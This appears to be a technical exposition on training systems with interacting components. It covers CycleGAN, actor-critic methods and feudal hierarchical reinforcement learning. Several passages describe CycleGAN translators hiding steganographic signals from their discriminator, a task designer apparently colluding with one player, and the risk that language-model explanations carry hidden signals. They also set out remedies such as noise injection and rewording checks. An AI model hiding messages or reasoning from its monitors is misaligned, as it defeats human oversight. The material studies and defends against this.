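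The usual GAN losses are not enough for this task. They reward G for producing convincing maps, but G could give every photograph a convincing map of somewhere else. Zhu and colleagues therefore required that an image survive a round trip. The reconstruction loss, which they call cycle consistency, is the average pixel difference between an image and its reconstruction:

L_rec = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

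The full objective is

L = L_adv(G, D_Y) + L_adv(F, D_X) + λ·L_rec

The translators minimize L and the discriminators maximize it. The weight λ was 10. A squared-error version of the adversarial terms made training more stable.

The adversarial and reconstruction terms both improve the translation. When CycleGAN was tested on converting street photographs into maps of labelled objects, training with the full loss scored 0.16 for overlap with the correct labels, compared with 0.07 for the adversarial terms alone and 0.02 for the reconstruction term alone. The low score for reconstruction alone is expected, because two translators that copied their input would reconstruct it perfectly.

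### Which components are opposed and which cooperate

G is opposed to D_Y, and F is opposed to D_X. The two discriminators have no direct effect on each other's losses. G also has no direct effect on D_X, which receives only real photographs and F's translations of real maps. Likewise, F has no direct effect on D_Y.

G and F cooperate because the only term that depends on both is λ·L_rec, and both minimize it. If the discriminators are frozen, the translators pass the potential test exactly. Neither translator's adversarial term depends on the other's parameters, so L itself is a potential function for the pair. Once the discriminators train too, the whole system has no potential, as in an ordinary GAN. But the discriminators can change only the adversarial terms, so the reconstruction loss remains the same function throughout training, and both translators always minimize it.

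### The hidden signal

Zhu and colleagues noticed that reconstructions were often close to the originals even when one kind of image, such as a photograph, held much more information than the other, such as a map. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler investigated why in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

Researchers trained CycleGAN for 500 passes through about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They then used it to translate a photograph it had not trained on into a map and back. The photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, but the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstructed photograph. The researchers saw similar results with almost every photograph they tried, and with systems trained on other datasets.

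Chu and colleagues amplified local contrast in the generated map and found that areas that looked plain contained a fine texture that a real map did not have. They ran four tests to find out what this texture did.

The first test added random noise to the map and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed, averaged over 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction nearly as much as any amount of noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly between neighbouring pixels did far less damage. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, pixel-level variation rather than in the visible map.

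In the second test, they added a tree to a grass field in the photograph, then made another version with the tree in a different place. They translated both versions into maps and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the photograph reconstructed from it showed both trees and had no unexpected flaws. Each change extended far beyond the tree's location, but the tree still appeared when they removed the distant part. Adding the same change to an unrelated map did not always produce a tree and sometimes produced visible errors, so the signal was not a universal code for "tree".

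In the third test, Chu and colleagues added a signal directly to an arbitrary map, using gradient descent to adjust its pixels until F turned the map into a chosen target photograph. A change too faint to see was enough for virtually any starting map. The adjusted map is an adversarial example, an input with small, calculated changes that make a network produce a chosen output.

The fourth test repeated this at different stages of training. As training went on, a smaller change was enough to produce a convincing target, so F had become more sensitive to faint signals while G was learning to produce them.

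### Why the losses reward hiding

A single training step shows how this comes about:

1. G translates a photograph into a map, and F translates the map back. Any roof dots missing from the result raise the reconstruction loss.
2. The gradient of that loss passes back through F to the map. For every map pixel, it gives the direction of change that would bring the dots back. Calculating an adversarial example uses the same kind of gradient.
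3. The update moves G's parameters toward making those changes and F's parameters toward responding to them.
4. D_Y opposes the changes only as far as it can use them to tell G's maps from real ones.

D_Y is not well suited to this. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) points out that D_Y never receives a real map and a generated map of the same place. It has to learn what maps look like in general, and it can easily miss a faint texture.

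We can reduce the situation to two numbers. Suppose a photograph has one detail s, equally likely to be +1 or −1, that a map has no visible way of showing. G adds u·s to the map, and F multiplies this signal by v, so the squared reconstruction error is (1 − uv)². Suppose also that the discriminator costs G an amount u², because larger marks are easier to detect. Joint training of u and v then descends the single function

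(1 − uv)² + u²

This function approaches zero as u shrinks and v = 1/u grows. A fainter signal and a more sensitive F are therefore better, which matches the trend that Chu and colleagues measured during training.

Chu and colleagues attribute the hiding to the difference in information between the two kinds of image. Many photographs correspond to one map, so a translation that hides nothing cannot be reversed exactly. This is probably only part of the explanation. Bashkirova and colleagues also trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another while the background, lighting and viewpoint stayed the same. Each image had one correct translation, but the reconstructions were still very sensitive to faint noise. A hidden signal may be easier to learn than a correct translation. In one of Bashkirova and colleagues' street scenes, CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and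 part tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly.

### A team without a plan

A shared loss term can thus lead some parts of a system to cooperate even when the system also contains opponents. The discriminators did not prevent the translators from cooperating, but they favored a hidden signal, because a visible one would have increased G's loss.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as collusion and discusses it alongside a similar one from reinforcement learning. In a method called PAIRED, one component designs tasks for two players. Both the task designer and the higher-scoring player, called the antagonist, are rewarded for the difference between the players' scores. When researchers applied PAIRED to a simulated robot, the task designer appeared to make the task easier for the antagonist and harder for the other player. The researchers did not fully establish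 how it distinguished the two. As in CycleGAN, two components shared an objective that the developers expected other parts of the system to constrain.

Words such as "collusion" and "cheating" can overstate what happened in CycleGAN, because no component represents a plan to hide anything. Each translator is a fixed series of calculations from one image to another, and its input contains no information about the discriminator or a human observer. The discriminator influences G only through the gradients that adjust G's parameters. In the third test, gradient descent on the pixels of a single map was enough to produce such a signal.

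### Removing the signal

If faint noise destroys the hidden signal, adding noise between the translators during training should make hiding less useful. In the two-number model, noise of standard deviation n adds v²n² to the error, so making F very sensitive now increases this part of the error. The best signal then has u² = n − n² for n below 1. At n = 0.01, u is about 0.1 and the error falls to 1 percent of its value without a signal. At n = 0.5, u rises to 0.5 and half the error remains. From n = 1 upward, it is best to have no signal. Weak noise can therefore lead to a stronger hidden signal instead of a map without one.

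Bashkirova and colleagues tested two remedies, added noise and a "guess" discriminator. The discriminator receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and learns to pick out the reconstruction. To measure how much information was hidden, they replaced every colour in the generated map with the nearest colour used in real maps, which erases faint variation, and recorded how much worse the reconstruction became. The table gives this measure, along with the reconstruction's sensitivity to noise and the accuracy of translating photographs or video-game frames into maps or object labels.

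| Task and method | Hidden information | Noise sensitivity | Translation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game frames, CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 0.226 |
| Game frames, with noise | 9.2 | 94 | 0.240 |
| Game frames, with guess discriminator | 11.4 | 213 | 0.237 |
| Aerial photographs, CycleGAN | 21.8 | 251 | 0.233 |
| Aerial photographs, with noise | 12.3 | 222 | 0.242 |
| Aerial photographs, with guess discriminator | 7.5 | 235 | 0.241 |

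Both remedies removed much of the hidden information but not all of it, and translation improved only slightly. A system trained on matched pairs reached an accuracy of 0.404 on the game frames. The guess discriminator's effect is hard to isolate because those runs also cut the weight on the reconstruction loss from 10 to 2 or less, which by itself weakens the reward for hiding information. The effect of noise on the aerial photographs is easier to isolate because the weight stayed at 10.

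The benefit was larger in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection* (Löhdefink and Fingscheidt, 2022), where the system learned to label objects in street scenes with the help of matched examples. Adding noise between the translators raised the overlap with the correct labels by 5.7 percentage points. This result was only 4.9 points better than that of the same labelling network trained without a round trip, so without the noise, the reconstruction task had made labelling slightly worse.

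*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to remove the hidden signal, using microscope images. Utz and colleagues used a CycleGAN to turn drawn outlines of cell nuclei into realistic images, then trained a separate network on those images to find nuclei. In an extreme case, the generated image showed one nucleus, but the second translator recovered nearly the entire drawing from it. Filtering out the finest half of the image's detail before reconstruction eliminated the hidden signal, as far as they could observe. Adding noise did too, while a denoising network left some of the signal. On the more varied of two datasets, the nucleus finder's score under a strict matching rule rose from 43.3 with plain CycleGAN to 67.4 with the filter and 62.4 with the denoiser. With noise it averaged 44.5 and varied widely between runs, probably because the noise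 destabilized GAN training. Even with the filter, the generated images did not fully match the original drawings, so Utz and colleagues used the reconstructed drawings, which did match, as labels.

Another approach, from *Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018), is to add a separate code that carries whatever the translated image cannot show, so that this information need not be hidden in the image. The paper compared this with a CycleGAN that received random numbers meant to vary its output. That CycleGAN produced shoes in different colours from a real line drawing, but it produced the same shoe every time from a drawing that the other translator had made from a photograph, because the hidden signal had already determined the colour. With the separate code, the shoes varied in both cases and noise in the drawing did less damage.

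*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a similar side channel to stop translators from inventing objects. The training data were brain scans in which only the target type showed tumours, which pushes an ordinary translator to add tumours to healthy brains. CycleGAN wrongly produced tumour in 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels, and StegoGAN in 1.1. The side channel needed a penalty for overuse, because without one the network could send everything through it, and image quality collapsed.

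Some designers relaxed the reconstruction requirement instead. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Adversarial Consistency Loss* (2020) requires only that the returned image resemble the original, and *CycleGAN with Better Cycles* (2024) partly replaces pixel comparison with a comparison of general features, such as whether a zebra has realistic stripes. The original pixel-level idea is still used in work such as *CycleDiff* (2025), which combines a reconstruction loss with diffusion models.

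### Round trips through language

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for interpreting language models that has a similar structure. The method jointly trains two language models. One describes a third model's internal state in words, and the other reconstructs the state from that description. The text takes the place of CycleGAN's map, and people want to read it as an explanation.

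Natural language autoencoders could have the same weakness. As the Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* notes, reconstruction error can be low even when the text is illegible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a training safeguard against descriptions that the second model can use but people cannot understand. Even legible text could hide a signal in its exact wording. CycleGAN suggests a further check, which is to reword a description without changing its meaning and see whether the reconstruction is still accurate.

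## Actor and critic in reinforcement learning

An actor and a critic each learn from what the other produces. Their losses don't share a term, unlike the losses that make CycleGAN's two translators cooperate. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to improve the actor. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, works this way.

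### One update

Suppose the system is in state s, takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Write V(s) for the critic's estimate of the discounted total reward from s onward, and π(a|s) for the probability that the actor chooses a in s. One update has three steps:

1. Compute the prediction error, δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s). This compares the critic's estimate before the action with the reward that arrived plus the estimate for the new state.
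2. Move the critic to reduce the error. If the critic stores one number per state, the update is V(s) → V(s) + β·δ, where β is the critic's learning rate.
3. Move the actor's parameters θ by θ → θ + α·δ·∇log π(a|s), where α is the actor's learning rate. The gradient points in the direction that makes action a more likely, so a positive error makes the action more likely and a negative error makes it less likely.

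For example, let V(s) = 2, r = 1, V(s′) = 3 and γ = 0.9. The error is 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7, so the outcome was better than the critic predicted. With both learning rates at 0.1, the critic's estimate of V(s) rises to 2.17. If the actor has one parameter and was choosing between two actions with equal probability, the probability of the chosen action rises from 0.50 to 0.52.

The critic's part of this update is temporal-difference learning, which trains each estimate on the next one. PPO combines the errors δ from the current step and many later ones into one number, the advantage. *Start Classifying* (2026) gives its formula as Σ (γλ)ˡ·δₜ₊ₗ. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the actor relies on the critic. At λ = 0 the advantage is the single error δₜ. At λ = 1 the estimates for later states cancel out, leaving the rewards received minus V(s).

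### When the critic is wrong

In a task with one decision, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives a reward of 0.6. The actor chooses A with probability p, which is a sigmoid function of a single parameter θ and starts at 0.5. The critic stores a rating for each action. Its rating of B is correct, Q(B) = 0.6, but its rating of A is far too low, Q(A) = 0.

Suppose training adjusts the actor to raise the average rating, p·Q(A) + (1 − p)·Q(B). The slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)·(Q(A) − Q(B)), or 0.25 × (−0.6) = −0.15. With the true rewards it would be 0.25 × 0.4 = +0.10, so the actor moves in the wrong direction. One step with α = 1 lowers p to 0.46, which raises the critic's average rating of the policy from 0.30 to 0.32 but reduces the true expected reward from 0.80 to 0.785.

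The critic can correct Q(A) only when the actor tries A, which now happens less often. How quickly the actor recovers depends on the two learning rates. If we assume many small steps and average over the actor's random choices, we can solve for the lowest value p reaches before A's rating overtakes B's.

| Actor's learning rate relative to the critic's | Lowest probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
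| Equal | 0.47 |
| 10 times higher | 0.18 |
| 100 times higher | 0.0000000002 |

In the last case, the actor would try A about once in five billion choices, so training would end long before the critic's error was corrected. More generally, a policy optimized against an inaccurate critic may never explore enough for the critic to become accurate (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016, *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*).

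A wrong critic does less harm if the actor learns from actual rewards and the critic only supplies a baseline to subtract from them. Without a baseline, choosing A in the example pushes θ by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and choosing B pushes it by −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3. The average is 0.10, the correct slope, but the two pushes point in opposite directions. Subtracting a baseline of 0.8, the policy's true expected reward, makes both pushes 0.10. A wrong baseline makes the pushes differ again but leaves their average at 0.10.

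### Distinct losses that are not opposed

The critic's loss is its squared prediction error, and the actor's loss is the negative of the critic's estimate of the actor's expected reward. Both losses can reach their minimum at the same time. In the example, this happens when the critic rates both actions correctly and the actor always chooses A. In the original GAN game, by contrast, any change that lowers one component's loss raises the other's.

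The two losses also fail the potential test, so they do not amount to one objective. Let the critic's loss be half the squared error of each rating, weighted by how often the actor chooses that action. The cross term in the actor's row of the matrix, which measures how Q(A) affects the actor's slope, is −p(1 − p). The matching term in the critic's row is the same number multiplied by the critic's error, 1 − Q(A). The two terms have the same sign when the critic underestimates A and opposite signs when it overestimates A, and opposite signs are the condition for rotation. When the critic is right, its term is zero and the influence runs only from critic to actor. Since the error changes during training, no fixed weighting makes the matrix symmetric.

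In longer tasks, the reward that follows a state depends on the actor's later actions, so even an accurate critic's estimates depend on the actor.

Pfau and Vinyals showed how an actor and a critic can become adversaries: a GAN is a modified actor-critic method in an unusual environment. The actor's action sets every pixel of an image. The critic then receives either this image or a real one, chosen at random, and the reward is 1 for a real image and 0 for a generated one. For the method to match a GAN, the actor must not receive the real image, the critic must use the discriminator's loss, and the actor must not update when the critic receives a real image.

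In this environment the actor cannot change the reward, so the true gradient of expected reward is always zero. But the critic learns only which features correlate with reward, not which cause it. If real images tend to be sharper, the critic rates sharpness highly and the actor learns to produce sharper images. The reward stays the same, so the critic lowers its rating of sharpness, and the process repeats with whatever the actor does next. In an ordinary task, an actor that moves toward a correctly rated action receives more reward, which confirms the rating. On this account, the conflict in a GAN comes from the actor's lack of influence over the reward rather than from having one network act and another evaluate. Pfau and Vinyals support this account with a construction rather than an experiment, but the account explains why two similar designs behave differently.

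### The limit of an exact critic

Let J(θ) be the expected discounted reward of a policy with parameters θ. The policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives its slope:

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ q(s, a)·∇π(a|s)

Here q(s, a) is the true expected future reward after taking action a in state s, and d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in s. An actor-critic method replaces q with the critic's estimate. If this estimate is exact before every actor update, the actor follows the gradient of J, and its training has one objective. This resembles the GAN theorem, in which the generator minimizes a single quantity against a perfect discriminator, except that J is the reward the designers wanted to maximize.

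In *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021) worked out what is missing from the actor's update when the critic is not exact. They distinguish between putting the critic into the formula above and taking the slope of the critic's average rating of the policy in the starting states. The second method gives weight only to starting states, so its update can differ from the policy gradient even when the critic is perfect.

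In both versions, the missing part of the actor's slope involves the critic's residual, which is the average amount by which the reward plus the next estimate exceeds the current estimate. In the second version, the missing part is the slope of the average residual over the states and actions the policy visits. In the two-action example, the residual is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the missing part is 0.25 × (1 − 0) = 0.25. Adding this to the actor's wrong slope of −0.15 gives the correct slope of 0.10. The correction makes the actor more likely to visit states and actions that the critic underestimates.

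Wen and colleagues estimated the correction with a third component, a residual critic, which learns to predict the total of future residuals. In a small maze, the corrected method learned fastest. The uncorrected method that used the policy gradient formula reached a similar final reward but needed over 150,000 more environment steps. The correction also sped up learning on three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged runner. Ten critic updates per actor update worked better than one, as expected if the critic's accuracy matters, and the residual critic worked better still. These comparisons used only three to five runs each, and the residual critic became unstable unless the researchers limited the size of the residuals.

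### Updates that follow no objective

Even if the critic's values are exact, a practical actor may not follow the gradient of expected reward, because of how most algorithms handle the discount. In the true gradient of discounted reward, the update for the action at time t is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, this factor is below 0.01 by step 500, so the actor would learn almost nothing from late actions. Most algorithms drop the factor but keep the discount in the critic's values.

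Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In their counterexample, the actor must choose correctly in two successive states to earn a reward of 1. Separate parameters control p₁ and p₂, the probabilities of choosing correctly in the first and second states. The update for the first parameter is γ·p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂, and the update for the second is p₁·p₂(1 − p₂). If these updates formed a gradient, the derivative of each with respect to the other's parameter would be the same. With both probabilities at 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the derivatives are 0.056 and 0.063, and they differ for every γ below 1.

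The failure in this counterexample is mild because the actor still improves at every step. Dividing the first update by γ gives the gradient of p₁·p₂, the probability of earning the reward. The update therefore meets the looser standard that allows each parameter its own positive weight. In larger problems where states share parameters, such a weighting may not exist.

In their other, more troubling example, an actor with a single parameter must choose a₁ with the same probability p in every state. The first choice gives a reward of 1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂. The second gives −2 for a₁, followed by 100, and 2 for a₂, followed by −100. With γ = 0, the critic's values count only immediate rewards, so the first choice contributes 2p(1 − p) to the parameter's update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The sum is negative, so the actor learns always to choose a₂. This gives the lowest possible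 total reward, −99, and the lowest possible first reward. If training had kept the discount factor, the second choice would have had no weight and the actor would have learned to choose a₁. An update to a single parameter always has a potential, so training does have one objective here, which is to make a₁ as unlikely as possible. Nota and Thomas write that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 in longer tasks.

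Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight algorithms of this type in a popular software library, including PPO. All of them omitted the factor, and only one of the original papers acknowledged the omission. In an October 2026 revision, they add that the theorem does not automatically cover each complete algorithm, because several also reuse old data or change the update in other ways. They consider it an open question why methods that omit the factor work so well. When γ = 1 the problem disappears, because the update is then the true gradient of undiscounted reward. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the practical update as a biased approximation of the undiscounted gradient.

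The critic's update generally has no potential either. Suppose one state always leads to a second, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Temporal-difference learning moves V₁ toward γ·V₂ and V₂ toward 1. V₂ affects the update to V₁ but not the reverse, so the matrix in the potential test has rows (1, −γ) and (0, 1). This is the one-way case again, within a single component, and it arises because a stop-gradient treats the target r + γ·V(s′) as fixed. As Wen and colleagues note, following the full gradient would require two independent samples of what happens next, which a system acting in the real world rarely gets.

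In this two-state example the estimates still settle at the correct values, V₂ = 1 and V₁ = γ. Nota and Thomas cite a more general guarantee for critics that compute a weighted sum of fixed features and learn from the current policy's behaviour. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, for which temporal-difference learning can diverge.

### Training the actor as a leader

One way to make the actor follow the gradient of expected reward is to treat it as a leader and the critic as its follower. *Beyond backpropagation* (Zucchet and Sacramento, 2022) gives the general formula for a leader's gradient. The formula adds a response term to the ordinary gradient, which estimates how the follower's parameters will change when the leader's do and how much that change affects the leader's objective.

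In the two-action example, choosing A more often would give the rating of A more weight in the critic's training, which would raise that rating. The response term is 0.25, so the leader's slope is −0.15 + 0.25 = 0.10. This equals the true slope even though the critic is still wrong. Wen and colleagues proved that the leader's gradient is the policy gradient in general, provided the critic stores a separate value for every state and action and learns from the current policy's behaviour. In their tests with neural networks, however, the method performed no better than the ordinary one.

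In *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) blamed this kind of result on numerical instability. The response term requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the critic's loss, and the usual approximation of the inverse can produce very large errors. Their algorithm, BLPO, uses a more stable approximation built from a few randomly chosen columns of the matrix, and gives the critic several updates for each actor update.

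They prove that, with high probability, BLPO comes close to a point where the critic is near its best response and the leader's slope is near zero. The number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the difficulty of the problem, though the approximation leaves some error. The proof assumes that the critic computes a weighted sum of fixed features, so that its loss has a single minimum. The result doesn't guarantee that the actor finds the best policy, because the leader's slope can also be zero at a local optimum.

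In tests with small neural networks and 15 random seeds per task, BLPO matched or outperformed PPO on every task. It learned significantly better policies for two simulated walking robots and needed fewer samples on two pendulum tasks. Results were worse on some tasks when Prakash and colleagues kept the extra critic updates but removed the response term, or when they only raised the critic's learning rate, so a better-trained critic does not explain all of the gain. BLPO took longer per step, most noticeably on simple tasks where the simulator is fast.

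These critics were neural networks, so the theorem does not cover the experiments. The algorithm also reuses data in a way that biases the response term, and caps the term's size. The tests show that a rough estimate of the critic's response can help the actor, but they do not show that the actor then follows the exact gradient of expected reward.

### Shared layers

In practice, the actor and critic often share most of a network instead of having separate parameters. The network splits only at the end, into one output for action probabilities and another for the value estimate. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, L = L_actor + c·L_critic. For a single batch of experience, with the advantages and the critic's targets held fixed, this sum is a single function that gradient descent can minimize. But the function changes with each new batch, because the actor that generates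 the experience has changed and the advantages are new.

The weight c has no natural value because one loss concerns reward and the other concerns accuracy. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) argued that improving one objective in shared layers can damage the other, whatever the weight. Its method trains separate actor and critic networks for a while, then runs an auxiliary phase in which the actor's network also learns to predict the critic's targets, with a penalty for changing its action probabilities. This lets the actor's network learn useful features from value prediction without constantly disrupting the policy.

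The method learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO with shared layers in nearly all 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Separate training also showed that one pass over the data was about right for the actor, while the critic's objective benefited from around six extra passes in each auxiliary phase. A version with a single network did almost as well when a stop-gradient kept the critic's loss from changing the shared layers outside the auxiliary phase, so most of the benefit came from blocking the critic's loss rather than from having a second network.

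In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) proposed a deeper reason to separate the actor and critic: they need different information. In their example, a system inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor needs to know only whether the current part is good. The critic needs to know how many parts remain, because that determines the future reward, but this number is irrelevant to whether the current part should be accepted. A shared network with limited capacity may be unable to meet both needs.

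To test this, they measured how much information the networks' internal features contained about various quantities. The table shows how these amounts changed on Procgen when they replaced a shared PPO network with separate ones.

| Information in the features | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the system is playing | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
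| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The separate networks also outperformed a shared network, even one with four times as many parameters. This is hard to reconcile with Cobbe and colleagues' view that sharing features is critical on Procgen. Garcin and colleagues offer the partial explanation that teaching the actor's network to predict value helped only with large and varied batches, which the auxiliary phase of Phasic Policy Gradient provides and ordinary PPO does not.

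The critic still influenced the actor when their networks shared no parameters. Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an additional training objective that organized its features by differences in value, and the actor began to collect experience that contained more information about value. The actor's network was no better at extracting this information, so the change was in the data. The critic could affect the actor only through the advantage, which uses the critic's estimates to determine which actions become more likely. Performance usually fell as a result. A critic can thus steer the actor toward experience that suits the critic's own loss, even though its only purpose is to help the actor and no term in the actor's loss rewards such experience.

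### Does learning to act require a critic?

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that the division into actor and critic may be hard to avoid. When a system learns to predict, the outcome shows what the prediction should have been, so it is always clear which way to adjust the system. When a system learns to act, the outcome shows what happened after the action it took, but not what would have happened after a different one. It may also be unclear which of many earlier actions caused a reward. Demski calls this the gradient gap. The proposed solution is to train a predictor of future reward first, since outcomes are enough to correct it, and then use it to judge actions.

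The main objection is that policy gradient methods can learn without a critic. They credit each reward to all the actions that came before it and rely on averaging to remove the errors, as in the two-action example without a baseline. Demski accepts this but replies that averaging works only if the system meets the same kind of situation repeatedly, which happens in a game that restarts but mostly not in an animal's life. Demski also discusses evolution, which improves behaviour without a predictor by selecting directly on reproductive success. But evolution learns only across generations, so an animal that learns within its lifetime still faces the gap.

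If the argument is right, a system that learns to act in a world that doesn't repeat will contain at least two components with different objectives, one for accuracy and one for reward. Demski worries that the predictor must also be protected from the actor's goals, because a predictor that learned to give convenient answers would corrupt the training of both. He describes such a system as two agents, although whether an actor and critic together count as one agent depends on more than their losses. Demski presents these claims as conjecture, and policy gradient methods are a counterexample to the strongest version, that learning to act always requires a learned predictor.

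### Critics in language-model training

Early reinforcement learning from human feedback trained language models using PPO with a critic, but critic-free methods have since become the default, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25, before any rescaling.

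The survey gives two reasons for the move to critic-free methods. Generating many answers to the same prompt reduces noise as a critic would, though it takes more computation. And a critic for a language model is usually another full-sized language model, which doubles the memory needed. The survey finds that critic-free methods match or exceed PPO in practice. This success is consistent with both Demski's reply and the objection, because developers can give a language model the same prompt as often as they like. With a fixed reward and no critic, only one component is learning, so the question of how two objectives combine does not arise.

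The main drawback of training without a critic is that every word of an answer receives the same credit. A critic can rate a partial answer, which helps identify the step where the reasoning went wrong. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), methods with a critic learned more from the same number of samples. The paper also tested generative critics, which overtook standard critics in longer training. *Start Classifying* trains the critic to choose among ranges of value instead of outputting a single number.

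*S3AC* (2026) lists many other recent critic-based methods, some of which apply PPO to large models while generating only one answer per prompt. This is useful when a task takes so long that generating a group of attempts would be impractical. Whether to use a critic remains unsettled, as reflected in the title of a November 2026 paper, *To Critic Or Not To Critic*.

The survey finds that when language-model training does use a critic, as in PPO, the critic only reduces noise. None of the surveyed methods trains the model directly to produce whatever the critic rates highly. An inaccurate critic is therefore less dangerous than in the two-action example, although it can still bias the model's updates when λ is below 1.

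## Manager and worker with separate rewards: hierarchical reinforcement learning

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, both components make decisions, whereas in actor-critic methods only the actor does. A manager sets a goal, and a worker chooses the actions to reach it. Designers can reward the worker for reaching the goal, for what happens in the environment, or for a mixture of the two. This choice determines how far the manager and worker share an objective and whether the manager's goals mean anything.

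### Feudal reinforcement learning

Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, modelled their multi-level system on a feudal estate. Each manager sets tasks for the level below and rewards or punishes it, and only the lowest level acts in the world.

Under a rule called reward hiding, a worker earns its reward for completing the task its manager set, even if the task was a mistake. If it fails the task but achieves the manager's own goal, it earns nothing. Reward hiding helps most early in training, when managers still choose tasks badly, because workers can learn skills before the system has ever reached its overall goal. Under a second rule, information hiding, each level receives only the information it needs at its own scale. A worker has no information about the task its manager received from above, and a top manager has none about how the levels below carried out its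 order.

Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a 32 × 32 maze with a goal in an unknown place. The top level covers the whole maze, and each region splits into four smaller ones at the next level down. A manager can order a move to the neighbouring region in any of four directions, or a search within the current region. Each level learns by Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimated value for every action in every state. A level updates its estimates only if every level below it carried out its order, so no manager learns from moves it did not order.

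At first the feudal system took longer to reach the goal than ordinary Q-learning, because it wasted many moves on impossible orders. It then overtook Q-learning, and the same thing happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. The lower levels had learned to get around the maze in general, including moves that didn't help the system reach the current goal. Neither system was carefully tuned, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

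Reward hiding also has drawbacks. A worker must learn every task its manager might set, useful or not, and a worker that knew the larger aim could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager.

Only the top manager's reward depends on finding the goal of the maze. Dayan and Hinton expected rewards and punishments to pass down the chain of leaders and followers until the whole system satisfied that manager. If every lower level carried out its orders perfectly, the top manager's training would have one objective, just as an actor's does when its critic is exact. Until then, a lower level can succeed by its own measure while the whole system fails.

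### Goals as directions: FeUdal Networks

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this idea with neural networks. Designers no longer have to divide up the environment, because the manager learns a space of its own in which to express goals. At each time step:

1. A perceptual network, which both components share, turns the game screen into a list of features.
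2. The manager converts these features into a point s in its learned space and outputs a goal g, which is a direction in that space.
3. The system adds up the most recent goals and compresses the sum into 16 numbers.
4. The worker produces 16 numbers for each possible action. The better an action's numbers match the compressed goal, the more likely the system is to take that action.

The compression in step 3 has no constant term, so the worker cannot learn to replace the goal with a fixed signal and ignore the manager.

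The worker earns a reward for moving in the directions that the manager recently chose:

rᴵ = (1/c)·Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to c

Here c is 10, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the movement and the goal. It is 1 when the movement is along the goal, 0 when it is at right angles and −1 when it is in the opposite direction. The worker is trained to maximize R + α·Rᴵ, where R is the return from the environment, Rᴵ is the return from following goals, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. This is less strict than Dayan and Hinton's rule, which hid the environment's reward from lower levels completely.

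The manager learns only from the environment's reward. Its update moves the goal along

A·∇cos(sₜ₊c − sₜ, gₜ)

where A is the advantage, measured with the manager's own critic. Suppose the space has two dimensions, the goal points east, and the system moves 60 degrees north of east. The worker's reward for this movement is cos 60° = 0.5, whatever happens in the environment. If the outcome was better than expected, with A = 2, and the learning rate is 0.1, the manager's goal turns about 10 degrees toward the direction the system actually took. If A = −2, it turns 10 degrees away.

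No gradient passes from the worker's actions back into the goal. The manager's update also applies a stop-gradient to the points s, treating them as fixed. Without the stop-gradient, the manager could raise the cosine by reshaping its space until every movement appeared to match the goal. The manager and worker are still not fully separate, because changes to their shared perceptual network affect both.

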